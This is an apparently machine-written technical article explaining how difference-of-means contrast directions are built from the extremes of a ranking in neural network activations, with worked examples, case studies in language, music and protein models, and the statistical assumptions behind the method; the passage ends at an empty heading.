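# Difference-of-means contrast directions: how they are built from the extremes of a ranking, and where they mislead

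## Activations, directions and the idea of a contrast

A difference-of-means contrast direction is a vector that researchers compute from a neural network's internal activity to try to find how the network represents some property of its input, such as how formal a text is or whether a statement is true. They take two groups of inputs that differ in the property, average the network's internal activity over each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting vector points from the second average towards the first. Researchers use it to estimate the property in new inputs, and to change what a network does by adding the vector to its internal activity while it runs. The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs, and most recent work applies it to large language models.

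### The residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, that is, stacks of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token the model keeps a vector, which is just a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model). At the bottom of the stack this vector encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. Each layer then computes two updates. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, while the update from the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, depends only on the vector at that one position. The layer adds both updates to the vector and overwrites nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step in essence as follows, omitting a rescaling operation:

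h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The vector after layer ℓ, written h(ℓ), is the initial vector plus everything the layers up to ℓ have added. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Because each layer only adds to the sum, its contribution can remain available to all later layers. For this reason, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction in the residual stream as global, even when researchers estimate it from a single layer.

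An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one token position, or the average of such lists over several positions. Researchers choose the layer and the positions. To find a direction behind chat models' refusals, Arditi and colleagues (2024) searched over layers and over the token positions just after the user's instruction, and kept the vector that worked best. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) averages over every token of a model's written-out reasoning.

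### Why a direction

One number in the list usually doesn't stand for one property, because many single units in language models respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. There is little reason to expect otherwise in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation there singles out the individual coordinates, so a property may lie along any direction.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that a property represented in a network lies along a direction. Moving an activation vector in that direction should strengthen the property, and how far a vector already extends in that direction should indicate how much of the property is present. The idea owes much to word embeddings, an older technique that assigns one vector to each word. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus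 "woman", as if one fixed offset encoded gender. Such patterns are less consistent than this famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a popular set of embeddings solved 75% of one collection of word analogies but under 30% of a larger one.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that every property a network uses has its own direction, is false. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a straight line can't represent that because it never returns to its starting point. The weak version, that some properties have directions, has a good deal of evidence behind it. But it is nearly impossible to refute, because any property found to lack a direction can be dismissed as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, location in the network, property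 and dataset.

Whether researchers find a direction for a property can depend on how they define it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and tried to read the state of the board from its activations with a linear rule. The rule was right 62 to 75% of the time when it classified discs as black or white, and 99% of the time when it classified the same discs as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move. A researcher who tried only black and white might have concluded that no such direction existed.

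### Six texts in two dimensions

Real activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose that human raters have scored six texts for formality from 1 to 10, and that a network has produced these (invented) activations:

| Text | Formality score | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | 9 | (7, 8) |
| Tax notice | 8 | (9, 6) |
| News report | 6 | (6, 6) |
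| Recipe blog | 5 | (5, 4) |
| Forum reply | 2 | (3, 5) |
| Message to a friend | 1 | (5, 3) |

A *quantile* here is a fixed share of a ranking, counted from one end. For example, the top tenth of 500 texts is the 50 with the highest scores. With six texts and a cut-off q of one third, the upper group contains the court ruling and the tax notice, the lower group contains the forum reply and the message, and the middle two texts are in neither group.

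The *centroid* of a group is its mean activation vector. The centroid of the ruling and the notice is (8, 7), and the centroid of the reply and the message is (4, 4). Subtracting the second from the first gives the contrast direction, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.8, 0.6).

*Projecting* a text's activation vector onto that direction means taking their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A seventh text, a cover letter with the activation vector (7, 5), projects to 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 8.6. The lower centroid projects to 5.6 and the upper one to 10.6, so the letter is three fifths of the way from casual to formal. The news report (8.4) and the recipe blog (6.4), which were not used to build the direction, also fall between the two centroids and in the right order. The order is wrong at the top, where the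 tax notice projects to 10.8 and the court ruling, which the raters thought more formal, projects to 10.4.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or direction that reads a property from activations. For example, a probe could project a text's activations onto the contrast direction and label the text formal if the result exceeds 8.1, the halfway point. Researchers often train a linear probe to separate two classes instead of subtracting means, and the two methods can give different vectors. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the trained probe gives the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while the difference of means gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

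To grade a probe, researchers often report the *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Pair each of the three more formal texts in the table with each of the three less formal ones, and the formal text has the higher projection in all nine pairs, an AUROC of 1.0. (A flattering figure, as four of the six texts helped to build the direction.)

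*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. Adding the unscaled difference (4, 3) to the message's activations (5, 3) gives (9, 6), the same activations as the tax notice. We would have to run a real model to find out whether this makes it write in the style of a tax notice.

### What the subtraction removes

The upper centroid alone is a poor contrast direction because it points almost the same way from the origin as the lower centroid. In the example, the centroids are (8, 7) and (4, 4), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.998. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in language models, because their activations cluster around a point well away from zero, and a plain average mostly reflects that shared offset.

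Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) showed this in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They averaged its activations separately over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and listed the vocabulary items closest to each average. The three lists were identical and began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean activation over ordinary training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and the science-fiction list included "interstellar".

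The choice of what to subtract also affects what the resulting vector represents. An earlier blog post, *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), compared two baselines for the sports stories. Subtracting the general mean gave a vector whose nearest words included "swirling" and "longing", which could come from any dramatic story. The nearest words became "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley" when the baseline was the mean of stories in several genres, because that subtraction cancelled what the stories had in common as stories. The post also discusses a vector made by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". If love and hate are not opposite ends of one line inside the network, that vector combines two features, more love and less hate.

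### Labels and rankings

In the simplest case, each input either has the property or lacks it, and the labels define the two groups. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used such labels for passages where a reasoning model backtracks, meaning it drops one approach and tries another. They had no matched passages without backtracking, so they subtracted the mean activation over their whole dataset.

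Even with only two labels, the comparison group has to be chosen carefully. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful", and then with "This film lasts two hours". The first pair contrasts two opposite opinions and the second contrasts an opinion with a statement that gives none, so the two vectors can differ even though both might be called positive sentiment.

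Many properties, however, come in degrees, such as formality, sentiment, the length of an answer and the activity of a single unit inside the network. For these, the ranked form of the method orders the examples by a score, takes the two ends as the upper and lower groups, and subtracts the lower centroid from the upper one. Sun and colleagues collected a model's answers to 1,000 school mathematics problems and compared those with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to those with fewer than 100, leaving out everything in between.

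In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) built a contrast direction from human ratings of how positive sentences are. They used a sentence-embedding model, which turns each sentence into one vector. The upper group contained sentences rated at least one standard deviation above the mean, and the lower group contained those rated at least one standard deviation below it. They scored new sentences by projecting their vectors onto the direction. Because they set the thresholds relative to each collection, they could also compare collections rated on different scales, one from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 10.

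Building a direction from the extremes of a ranking avoids an arbitrary cut in the middle. A graded score has no natural boundary, and a cut at 3 would put sentences rated 2.9 and 3.1 on opposite sides. Human scores are also noisy. In one of the collections that Lyngbaek and colleagues used, agreement between raters on sentiment was 0.34, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the side on which a middling sentence falls depends a lot on luck. Sentences from opposite ends are more likely to be ranked in the right order. However, the sentences in the middle then have no effect on the direction. In the same paper's data, the neutral sentences bulged away from the straight line between the extremes, which explains the "banana" in the title.

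### A short history

Class means are an old statistic, but their use inside language models is recent. In 2023 Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL with single contrasts such as love and hate. That October, Marks and Tegmark introduced "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a difference-of-means probe that identified directions separating true statements from false ones better than other linear probes did. In 2024 Tigges and colleagues reported a direction for the sentiment of film reviews, Rimsky and colleagues steered chat models with mean differences between two behaviours, and Arditi and colleagues published their refusal direction. In January 2026 *Selective Steering* (2026) called difference-in-means the "most established method" for constructing steering vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Where Do Models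 Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated the main result in two open models, where the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72 to 0.83. The method is also used outside machine learning. Lyngbaek and colleagues developed their version in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) for literary scholars, and *From Tone to Trajectory* (2026) applies the method to central banks' press conferences to trace how hawkish or dovish they sound from start to finish.

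### Why "candidate"

The subtraction always returns a vector. Sort a thousand texts into two piles by tossing a coin, and it returns one for the piles.

Even a real difference between the groups may not be the intended one. Suppose the second coordinate in the worked example tracks the length of a text, and the formal texts happened to be long. Length is then a *confound*, a feature other than the intended property that differs between the upper and lower groups. A long, rambling letter from a friend, with the activation vector (4, 9), would project to 8.6, the same as the cover letter. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that a direction recovered from finite contrastive data may pick up factors that occur together with the target. Wording can mislead in a similar way. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a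 change of phrasing reversed an apparent trend with model size.

Even if a direction tracks the right property, the network may not use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the claim that a property can be read from an activation and the claim that later computation uses it. Only an intervention, such as steering, gives evidence about the second claim. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" only for a structure that both predicts a concept and affects the behaviour connected with it. They add that even the refusal direction, which steers models well, may be one of several structures that produce refusal.

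Venhoff and colleagues use the word "candidate" in this provisional sense. They computed a steering vector at every layer and estimated how strongly each one affected the model's next-token predictions before choosing a layer. They passed over early layers whose vectors mostly reflected individual tokens.

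## Building a direction from the two ends of a ranking

The six-text example involved only two decisions, the score and the cut-off. Researchers make several more when they build a contrast direction in a real network, and most of them change the vector. The full procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a score that gives every example a number for the property.
2. Run the network on every example and record its activations.
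3. Pick a token position, or a span of positions to average over, so that each example x has one activation vector h(x) at each layer.
4. Rank the examples by score.
5. Choose a cut-off q. Examples at or below the q quantile form the lower group L, and examples at or above the 1 − q quantile form the upper group U.
6. Balance the groups in size and, where possible, in features other than the property.
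7. Average the activation vectors within each group.
8. Subtract the lower centroid from the upper one.
9. Scale the result.
10. Check which way it points.
11. Repeat for every layer and choose among the candidates.

Steps 7 and 8 amount to one formula, where |U| and |L| are the sizes of the groups:

d = (1/|U|) Σ_{x∈U} h(x) − (1/|L|) Σ_{x∈L} h(x)

### External and internal scores

External scores come from outside the network. They can be human ratings, another model's verdicts, or measured attributes such as the average pitch of a tune. Internal scores are quantities the network computes, such as the activation of one neuron, the projection onto a previously found direction, or the probability the network gives to its answer.

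*Emo-H2A* (2026), which drives a robot's face from a language model's internal states, uses people's ratings of words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance as an external score. It builds an axis for each quality from words at the two poles, then checks whether unseen words fall along the axis in the order of their ratings. The correlations were unstable with few pole words and levelled off beyond about 50, at averages between 0.68 and 0.78.

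A contrast direction depends heavily on the score used to rank the trials, as work on confidence shows. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) ranks trials by the confidence a model states in words, and contrasts the 25 highest ("Almost certain") with the 25 lowest ("No chance"). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) ranks them by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, and takes 75 trials from each end. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) builds two vectors for one model, one from a ranking by stated confidence and the other from a ranking by calibrated log-probability. A paper could call any of these vectors "the confidence direction", but taking a difference of means doesn't guarantee that they point the same way.

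Yes-or-no labels can also be external or internal. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) groups arguments by whether the model classified them as valid or invalid, because it studies what the model treats as valid. Using the true labels instead would move every argument the model misclassified to the other group.

A common internal score is the activation of a feature from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. With such a score, the cut-off can change which concept the direction represents. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the texts that activated one feature most strongly were about nuclear weapons, while weaker activations came from texts about international conflict in general. Another feature activated most strongly on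 the Space Shuttle, and its weaker activations included the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. A sparse feature is zero on most texts, so the lower group is only a sample of the texts tied at zero.

Ranking texts by internal scores from the same layer is also somewhat circular. If a researcher ranks texts by their projection onto a vector w and contrasts the two ends, the new direction must have a positive component along w, because the upper group's average projection is higher by construction. A positive component therefore only reflects how the groups were chosen.

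### Where to read the activations

In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. Averaging over tokens smooths out the quirks of single words but includes positions where the property may not be present yet. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) average over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Venhoff and colleagues include the token just before a backtracking passage, to capture the model's decision to backtrack as well as the backtracking itself.

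The choice of tokens also depends on the model's architecture. In *Steering Protein Language Models*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) average over all tokens in models that process a whole protein sequence at once, and use the last token in a model that processes it in order.

### Ranking, cutting and balancing

Researchers choose the high and low groups from a ranking by quantile, by a fixed number of examples, or by fixed score cutoffs. Fixed cutoffs give the groups the same meaning in every dataset, but the group sizes then depend on the data. Quantiles fix each group's share of the dataset, but the "high" group may not score very high if the dataset has few high-scoring examples.

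A score can also rank examples by something other than the intended property. Net charge is a sum over the amino acids in a protein, so ranking proteins by net charge largely ranks them by length. To get a direction for electric charge, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, divided each protein's net charge by its length before ranking.

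The formula still works when the groups differ in size, although the smaller group contributes more of the noise. Balancing the groups on other features matters more. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses only questions that the model answered correctly and spreads each group evenly over the four answer positions. Without that even spread, if the model were more confident when the answer was A, the confidence vector would partly represent answering A.

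*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) balances the two ends more strictly. It collects several confidence ratings for each question, contrasts the ratings above 0.75 with those below 0.25 within each question, and then averages over questions. This avoids comparing easy questions with hard ones, as a ranking pooled across questions would have done.

### Length and sign

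Dividing a direction by its length doesn't change the order in which examples project onto it, so a probe's AUROC stays the same. Length matters a great deal for steering, because it determines how far a given strength shifts the activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, keep the raw difference, so the size of the shift at strength 1 depends on the data. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) scales every direction to length one. Venhoff and colleagues scale theirs to the length of the mean activation.

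Hinjos and Urcelay's three directions had lengths of 3.70, 2.94 and 3.33, so adding them at the same raw strength would have changed activations by different amounts. They rescaled the directions to the typical activation length, about 28, and after each addition they shrank the sum back to the length of the original activation. Adding a direction at strength α therefore rotates the activation by roughly arctan(α), or about 33 degrees at their strongest setting of 0.642.

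Subtracting the lower group's mean from the upper group's always gives a direction that points towards higher scores, so the sign doesn't have to be chosen separately. This is an advantage over principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the differences between paired examples vary most but leaves its sign undetermined. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) therefore uses a majority vote of labelled examples at each layer to choose the sign.

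Which sign to use in steering is less obvious. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) computes a direction that points from neutral prompts to prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Subtracting it ought to make the model less suggestible, but the study checks this by trying positive and negative strengths at each layer on separate development questions and keeping the combination of layer and strength that most favours the correct answer.

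### Choosing among layers

A network with 32 layers yields at least 32 candidate directions, and more if the researcher also tries several token positions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that some researchers pick the candidate with the strongest or most interpretable effect by hand, while others use a statistic. The best of many candidates will look good partly by luck, so researchers have reason to choose the direction on one set of examples and report results on another.

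A cheap statistic is the separation index d′. It projects both groups onto the direction and divides the gap between their means by their typical spread:

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

P⁺ and P⁻ are the projections of the upper and lower groups. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that d′ requires no further runs of the network, because it reuses the activations used to build the direction. This reuse also makes d′ overstate how well the direction separates the groups. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found across 36 datasets that steering worked better where d′ was higher.

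The size of the raw activation gap between the groups is a poorer guide to whether steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the two across 50 behaviours. This is compatible with the earlier result if steering success depends on the gap relative to the spread.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures how closely difference vectors agree at each layer. It combines 5 prompt pairs with 100 questions to get 500 vectors per layer, then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. Layers where the vectors agreed more were more likely to steer well. Venhoff and colleagues chose layer 12 of their Llama model for all four reasoning behaviours, based on estimated effect on the output. Sofroniew and colleagues, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa, simply use a layer about two thirds of the way up the model.

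### Pitch and duration in a music model

*Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) applies the ranked method to the Multitrack Music Transformer, which generates orchestral music one event at a time. Pitch and duration suit the method because anyone can compute them exactly from the notes, in both the training music and the output.

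They cut the corpus at the 20th and 80th percentiles. For average pitch, the cuts fell at 60 (middle C) and 67.6 on the MIDI scale, which counts semitones. For average duration, they fell at 6.5 and 14.5 ticks. Each group contained 1,280 segments, and they took the activation vector from the last token of each segment. They report that other extreme percentiles also gave stable directions.

To steer, they added to each layer that layer's own direction times a strength α. With no opening music to continue, the model produced these averages:

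| Strength α | Pitch (MIDI number) | Duration (ticks) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 36.7 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 65.7 | 7.5 |
| +2 | 81.2 | 38.1 |

A straight line fitted to the results rose by 13.35 semitones per unit of α (r = 0.90), and the line for duration rose by 10.77 ticks per unit (r = 0.93). The reported p-values, 0.0009 and 0.0003, are what these correlations would give with nine data points. The correlations were therefore probably computed from the average output at each of nine strengths, which leaves out the variation among individual pieces.

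The straight-line fit also doesn't show that the response was asymmetric. At 13.35 semitones per unit, a strength of 2 should shift pitch by about 27 semitones in either direction, but it lowered pitch by 29 and raised it by only 15.5. Duration instead increased more than it decreased, because notes stopped shortening at about 3 ticks but could grow to five times their usual length.

Prokopiou and colleagues then gave the model 16 beats of unusually high or low music and steered the continuation the other way. They counted a success whenever the continuation moved in the intended direction. Steering upwards succeeded in 96.1% of cases and steering downwards in 85.6%, even though steering upwards had earlier produced the smaller shift. They suggest that the model is biased towards low pitches, but such a bias should make steering downwards easier.

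A more mundane explanation is that the music drifts back to what the model usually produces. The low openings had average pitches between 33 and 48, far below the model's usual 65.7, while the high ones were between 68 and 83. A continuation that returns to the usual register counts as a success, and it has much further to go after a low opening. Duration fits this pattern too. Long openings were further from the usual 7.5 ticks than short ones, and at the best strengths, shortening succeeded in 99.4% of cases and lengthening in 97.8%. The test did not include a strength of zero, so the size of the drift is unknown. Drift can't explain the whole effect, though, because when the researchers steered pitch and duration at once, continuations of high openings fell by about 35 semitones, far past the usual register.

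The two directions overlap. High passages in the corpus often have short notes, and the absolute cosine between the pitch and duration directions averaged 0.49 over the layers, with a peak of 0.81 at layer 3. At that layer, a step along the pitch direction also moves the activations along the duration line by four fifths of the step's length. *Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation* removes the overlap by subtracting from the duration vector v_d its projection onto the pitch vector v_p:

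v_d⊥ = v_d − (v_d · v_p / ‖v_p‖²) v_p

Subtracting a direction's component along v_p leaves a remainder at right angles to v_p. The remainder has 87% of the original direction's length when the cosine between that direction and v_p is 0.49, and only 59% when it is 0.81. Researchers use the same subtraction to remove a known confound. Prokopiou and colleagues compared four ways of combining the directions over 1,600 generations. Their degradation score measures how far the music departs from the corpus in harmony and rhythm. Music that scores up to about 3 still sounds coherent, and at about 10 it resembles random notes.

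| Method | Both attributes moved as intended | Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Gram–Schmidt, pitch vector kept whole | 88.5% | 2.14 |
| Simple addition | 85.2% | 2.31 |
| Gram–Schmidt, duration vector kept whole | 82.7% | 2.45 |
| Both vectors adjusted equally | 79.3% | 2.68 |

The 3.3-point gain over simple addition is modest, about 1.4 standard errors if each method had a quarter of the generations. Orthogonalising by adjusting the pitch vector did worse than leaving both vectors unchanged, so orthogonality alone doesn't explain the improvement.

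The pitch-first method succeeded in 82.2 to 96.1% of cases against contrary openings, depending on the combination. The hardest combination was turning high, short notes into low, long ones. Its degradation averaged 5.80, so many of those successes probably sounded bad.

### Long and short reasoning

In ThinkEdit, Sun and colleagues steered three models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using their contrast direction between long and short written reasoning. They added multiples of this direction between -0.08 and 0.08 at every layer.

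Adding the direction lengthened the reasoning of all three models. On 200 school mathematics problems, accuracy rose in the two larger models (by about 10% in the 8-billion-parameter one) and fell by about 10% in the smallest. On 140 hard competition problems, longer reasoning did not consistently help. Steering towards short reasoning lowered accuracy on both sets.

An attention update is the sum of the outputs of many *attention heads*. To find the parts of the network that push towards short reasoning, Sun and colleagues picked the 2% of heads whose outputs pointed most strongly in the short direction. They then removed the component along that direction from the heads' weights. In the 8-billion model, accuracy on school problems rose from 82.3% to 89.0%. Among the shortest 5% of its answers to the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. The edit mainly lengthened the very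 short answers, so it did not raise the average length of reasoning over all models and tests, which fell by 0.5%.

The largest gain was on multiple-choice questions in elementary mathematics, where the smallest model's score rose from 68.5% to 86.2%, but this had little to do with length. Sun and colleagues read the answers and found that the original model sometimes ignored the options and wrote out a result, while the edited model followed the format more reliably. Either the long and short groups differed in more than length, or length is linked in the network to how carefully it follows a question.

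### Proteins with more or less of a property

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Huang and colleagues used software to predict the heat stability and solubility of proteins resembling the enzyme lysozyme. For stability, they drew 100 sequences with predictions above 70°C for the upper group and 100 with predictions below 50°C for the lower group. For solubility, they drew 100 sequences with predicted probabilities above 0.8 and 100 with probabilities below 0.15.

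In the model ESM2, steering raised the average predicted stability of new proteins from 56.5°C to 82.2°C. Further training on the stable proteins raised it to 63.6°C. Steering also raised solubility in ESM2 from 0.29 to 0.49. Stability improved less in ProLLaMA, which reads in order, rising from 56.2°C to 67.7°C. The ESM models improved as the groups grew to about 100 sequences each, but ProLLaMA did best with 10 per group.

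Hinjos and Urcelay applied the same idea to hydrophobicity, charge and instability, using the top and bottom quartiles of a large protein database. They steered high-scoring proteins down and low-scoring ones up, then subtracted one effect from the other to cancel any change that steering causes regardless of direction. With plain steering, the two effects barely differed except at high strengths. When a second network moved each edited activation back towards realistic values, the difference appeared at much smaller strengths. Plain steering may have done poorly partly because they edited one layer of a very small model, whereas Huang and colleagues edited nearly all layers of larger ones.

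They also ran the procedure at strength zero, a control the music study lacked. The procedure repeatedly masks a tenth of the protein and has the model fill the gaps. Even without steering, water-attracting proteins became more hydrophobic and hydrophobic ones became less so. The rewriting also damaged the proteins. A confidence score for whether they fold into a definite shape fell from 0.37–0.65, depending on the starting set, to 0.23–0.32. Hinjos and Urcelay remark that earlier steering studies, including the one by Huang and colleagues, reported the property without checking whether the proteins folded.

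### Other centres

Some properties, such as backtracking or pride, have no natural opposite to serve as the lower end of the ranking. In such cases, Venhoff and colleagues subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the upper group. If the upper group makes up a fraction p of the examples, the result is exactly (1 − p) times the difference between its mean and the mean of all the other examples, so the middle of the ranking now affects the result. In the six-text example this gives (2.17, 1.67), which has almost the same direction as the earlier (4, 3) and just over half the length. The agreement depends on the middle texts lying near the line between the two ends. When they lie well to one side of it, the two methods give different directions.

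Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, and subtracted the mean activation over all emotions from the mean for each one. Some of the resulting vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. Their overall findings were the same without this step.

Matched pairs put the same content in both groups. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* renders about 50 prompts per behaviour twice from one template, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed. The mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the means, so the calculation is the same as for unpaired groups. Pairing helps because the topic and wording that two versions of a prompt share cancel in the subtraction. A ranking of existing texts rarely supplies such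 pairs.

A researcher who distrusts some of the examples can replace the mean with another estimate of the center. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tests several substitutes. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each coordinate, and a *trimmed mean* drops each coordinate's extreme values before averaging. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. *Median of means* splits the data into chunks, averages each chunk and takes the median of the averages. The choice makes a limited difference on ordinary data. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found a cosine similarity of 0.94 between directions built from geometric medians and those built from plain means.

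*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested robust alternatives to the mean on deliberately corrupted data, using six behaviours with 800 training pairs each. Plain means mostly tolerated 10 to 20% bad data. They tolerate wrong labels because mislabelling shrinks the expected difference without changing its direction. If a fraction ε of each group belongs in the other, the expected difference has (1 − 2ε) times its true length. At 20% the vector has 60% of its length, and rescaling restores it. In the experiments, mislabelling also made the vector much shorter but hardly turned it.

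Bad examples that all point the same way do more damage. When Anderson and colleagues replaced part of the data with pairs for another behaviour, the direction turned towards that behaviour, and steering often began to induce it. Most robust estimates of the centre gave nearly the same result as the plain mean, but Lee and Valiant's method, which gives less weight to examples further from the central part of the data, undid most of the damage except when the two behaviours had similar directions. In one such case, it gave less weight to the genuine examples and moved the result closer to the other behaviour's direction.

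## What the direction measures, and the assumptions behind it

With enough clean examples, the two centroids approach the true average activations at the two ends of the ranking. Their difference then has a simple formula that depends on how the average activation changes with the score.

### The covariance identity

Write E[h | s] for the mean activation vector of all examples with score s, and suppose that it is linear in the score:

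E[h | s] = a + b s

Here a and b are fixed vectors, and b lists how fast each coordinate rises or falls as the score rises. Researchers choose the groups by score alone, so the upper centroid is a + b s̄_U, where s̄_U is the upper group's mean score, and the lower centroid is a + b s̄_L. Subtracting cancels a. The entries of b are ordinary regression slopes, Cov(h, s)/Var(s), where Cov(h, s) is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the score. The contrast is therefore

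d = [Cov(h, s) / Var(s)] × (s̄_U − s̄_L)

Everything here except Cov(h, s) is a single number that affects only the length of d, so d points in the direction of the covariance between activations and score. As long as the mean activation is linear in the score, changing the cut-off changes the length of d but not its direction.

The six texts from the worked example roughly fit the formula. The regression slopes of their two coordinates on the formality score are 0.515 and 0.466, and the groups' mean scores, 8.5 and 1.5, are 7 apart, so the formula predicts a contrast of (3.6, 3.3). This is about 5 degrees away from the actual contrast, (4, 3), because the activations don't rise steadily with the score. The second coordinate, for example, is 3, 5, 4, 6, 6, 8 from the least formal text to the most formal.

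With yes-or-no labels, the formula needs no assumption about linearity, because a straight line can always join two points. EleutherAI, a research group, proves the exact version in a post on removing concepts from activations: if a fraction p of the examples have label Z = 1 and the rest have Z = 0, then Cov(h, Z) = p(1 − p) d. The result also applies to ranked groups. If we discard the middle of the ranking and label the upper group 1 and the lower group 0, the contrast is exactly proportional to the covariance of the remaining activations with that label. We need linearity only to get from the label back to the score.

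Neither formula accounts for why the activations and the score vary together. If a confound such as length correlates with the score, coordinates that track length will therefore also contribute to the vector, and the stronger the correlation, the more they contribute.

### Sliced inverse regression

Statisticians studied a close relative of this procedure decades before anyone applied it to language models. Ordinary regression predicts a response from a set of variables. In 1991 Li proposed the reverse, *sliced inverse regression*, which sorts the examples by the response, cuts the ranking into slices, and averages the variables within each slice. A contrast direction uses only the first and last slices.

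Li assumed that the response depends on the variables only through a few weighted sums. With a single sum, and in the notation used here, the model is

s = f(w·h, ε)

where w is a vector of weights, f is an unknown function and ε is noise independent of h. The averages are informative about w if the activations satisfy a *linearity condition*, which Tan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression*, restate: for every vector a, the mean of a·h given w·h must be a linear function of w·h. In other words, if we collect all examples with the same value of w·h and average their activations, that average must move along a straight line as the value changes.

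The line does not generally point along w. Let μ be the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix, the table of covariances between every pair of coordinates. Then

E[h | w·h] = μ + Σw × (w·h − w·μ) / (wᵀΣw)

so the line runs through μ in the direction Σw. Once we know w·h, the score carries no further information about h. Averaging over examples with a given score, or with any range of scores, therefore gives another point on the same line. Both centroids lie on it, and the contrast points along Σw. The function f can bend as much as it likes. Bending spaces the averages unevenly along the line but doesn't push them off it, so this result holds even where E[h | s] isn't linear in s.

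Elliptical distributions, such as the normal distribution, satisfy the condition. Their contours of equal density are ellipsoids with a common centre and shape, so we can stretch and squeeze the space until the ellipsoids become spheres. The weighted sum w·h then measures position along an axis through the centre. The stretched distribution is symmetric around this axis, so the points at any one position along it average to a point on the axis. Undoing the stretching maps the axis to a straight line in the direction Σw.

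Since w isn't known in advance, in practice the condition has to hold for every possible w. *Model-based SIR for dimension reduction* (Scrucca, 2018) explains that this is equivalent to the data having an elliptical distribution. The activations of a language model probably don't have one, because texts in French, computer code and poetry are likely to form separate clumps. Still, *Testing Predictor Contributions in Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Cook, 2004) cites a result that the condition holds approximately in many problems when there are many variables and only a few weighted sums matter. That is somewhat reassuring for activations with 4,096 coordinates. But the approximation depends on most projections of high-dimensional data looking nearly normal, and a direction that separates two kinds of input in a network could easily be an exception.

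### A case in two dimensions

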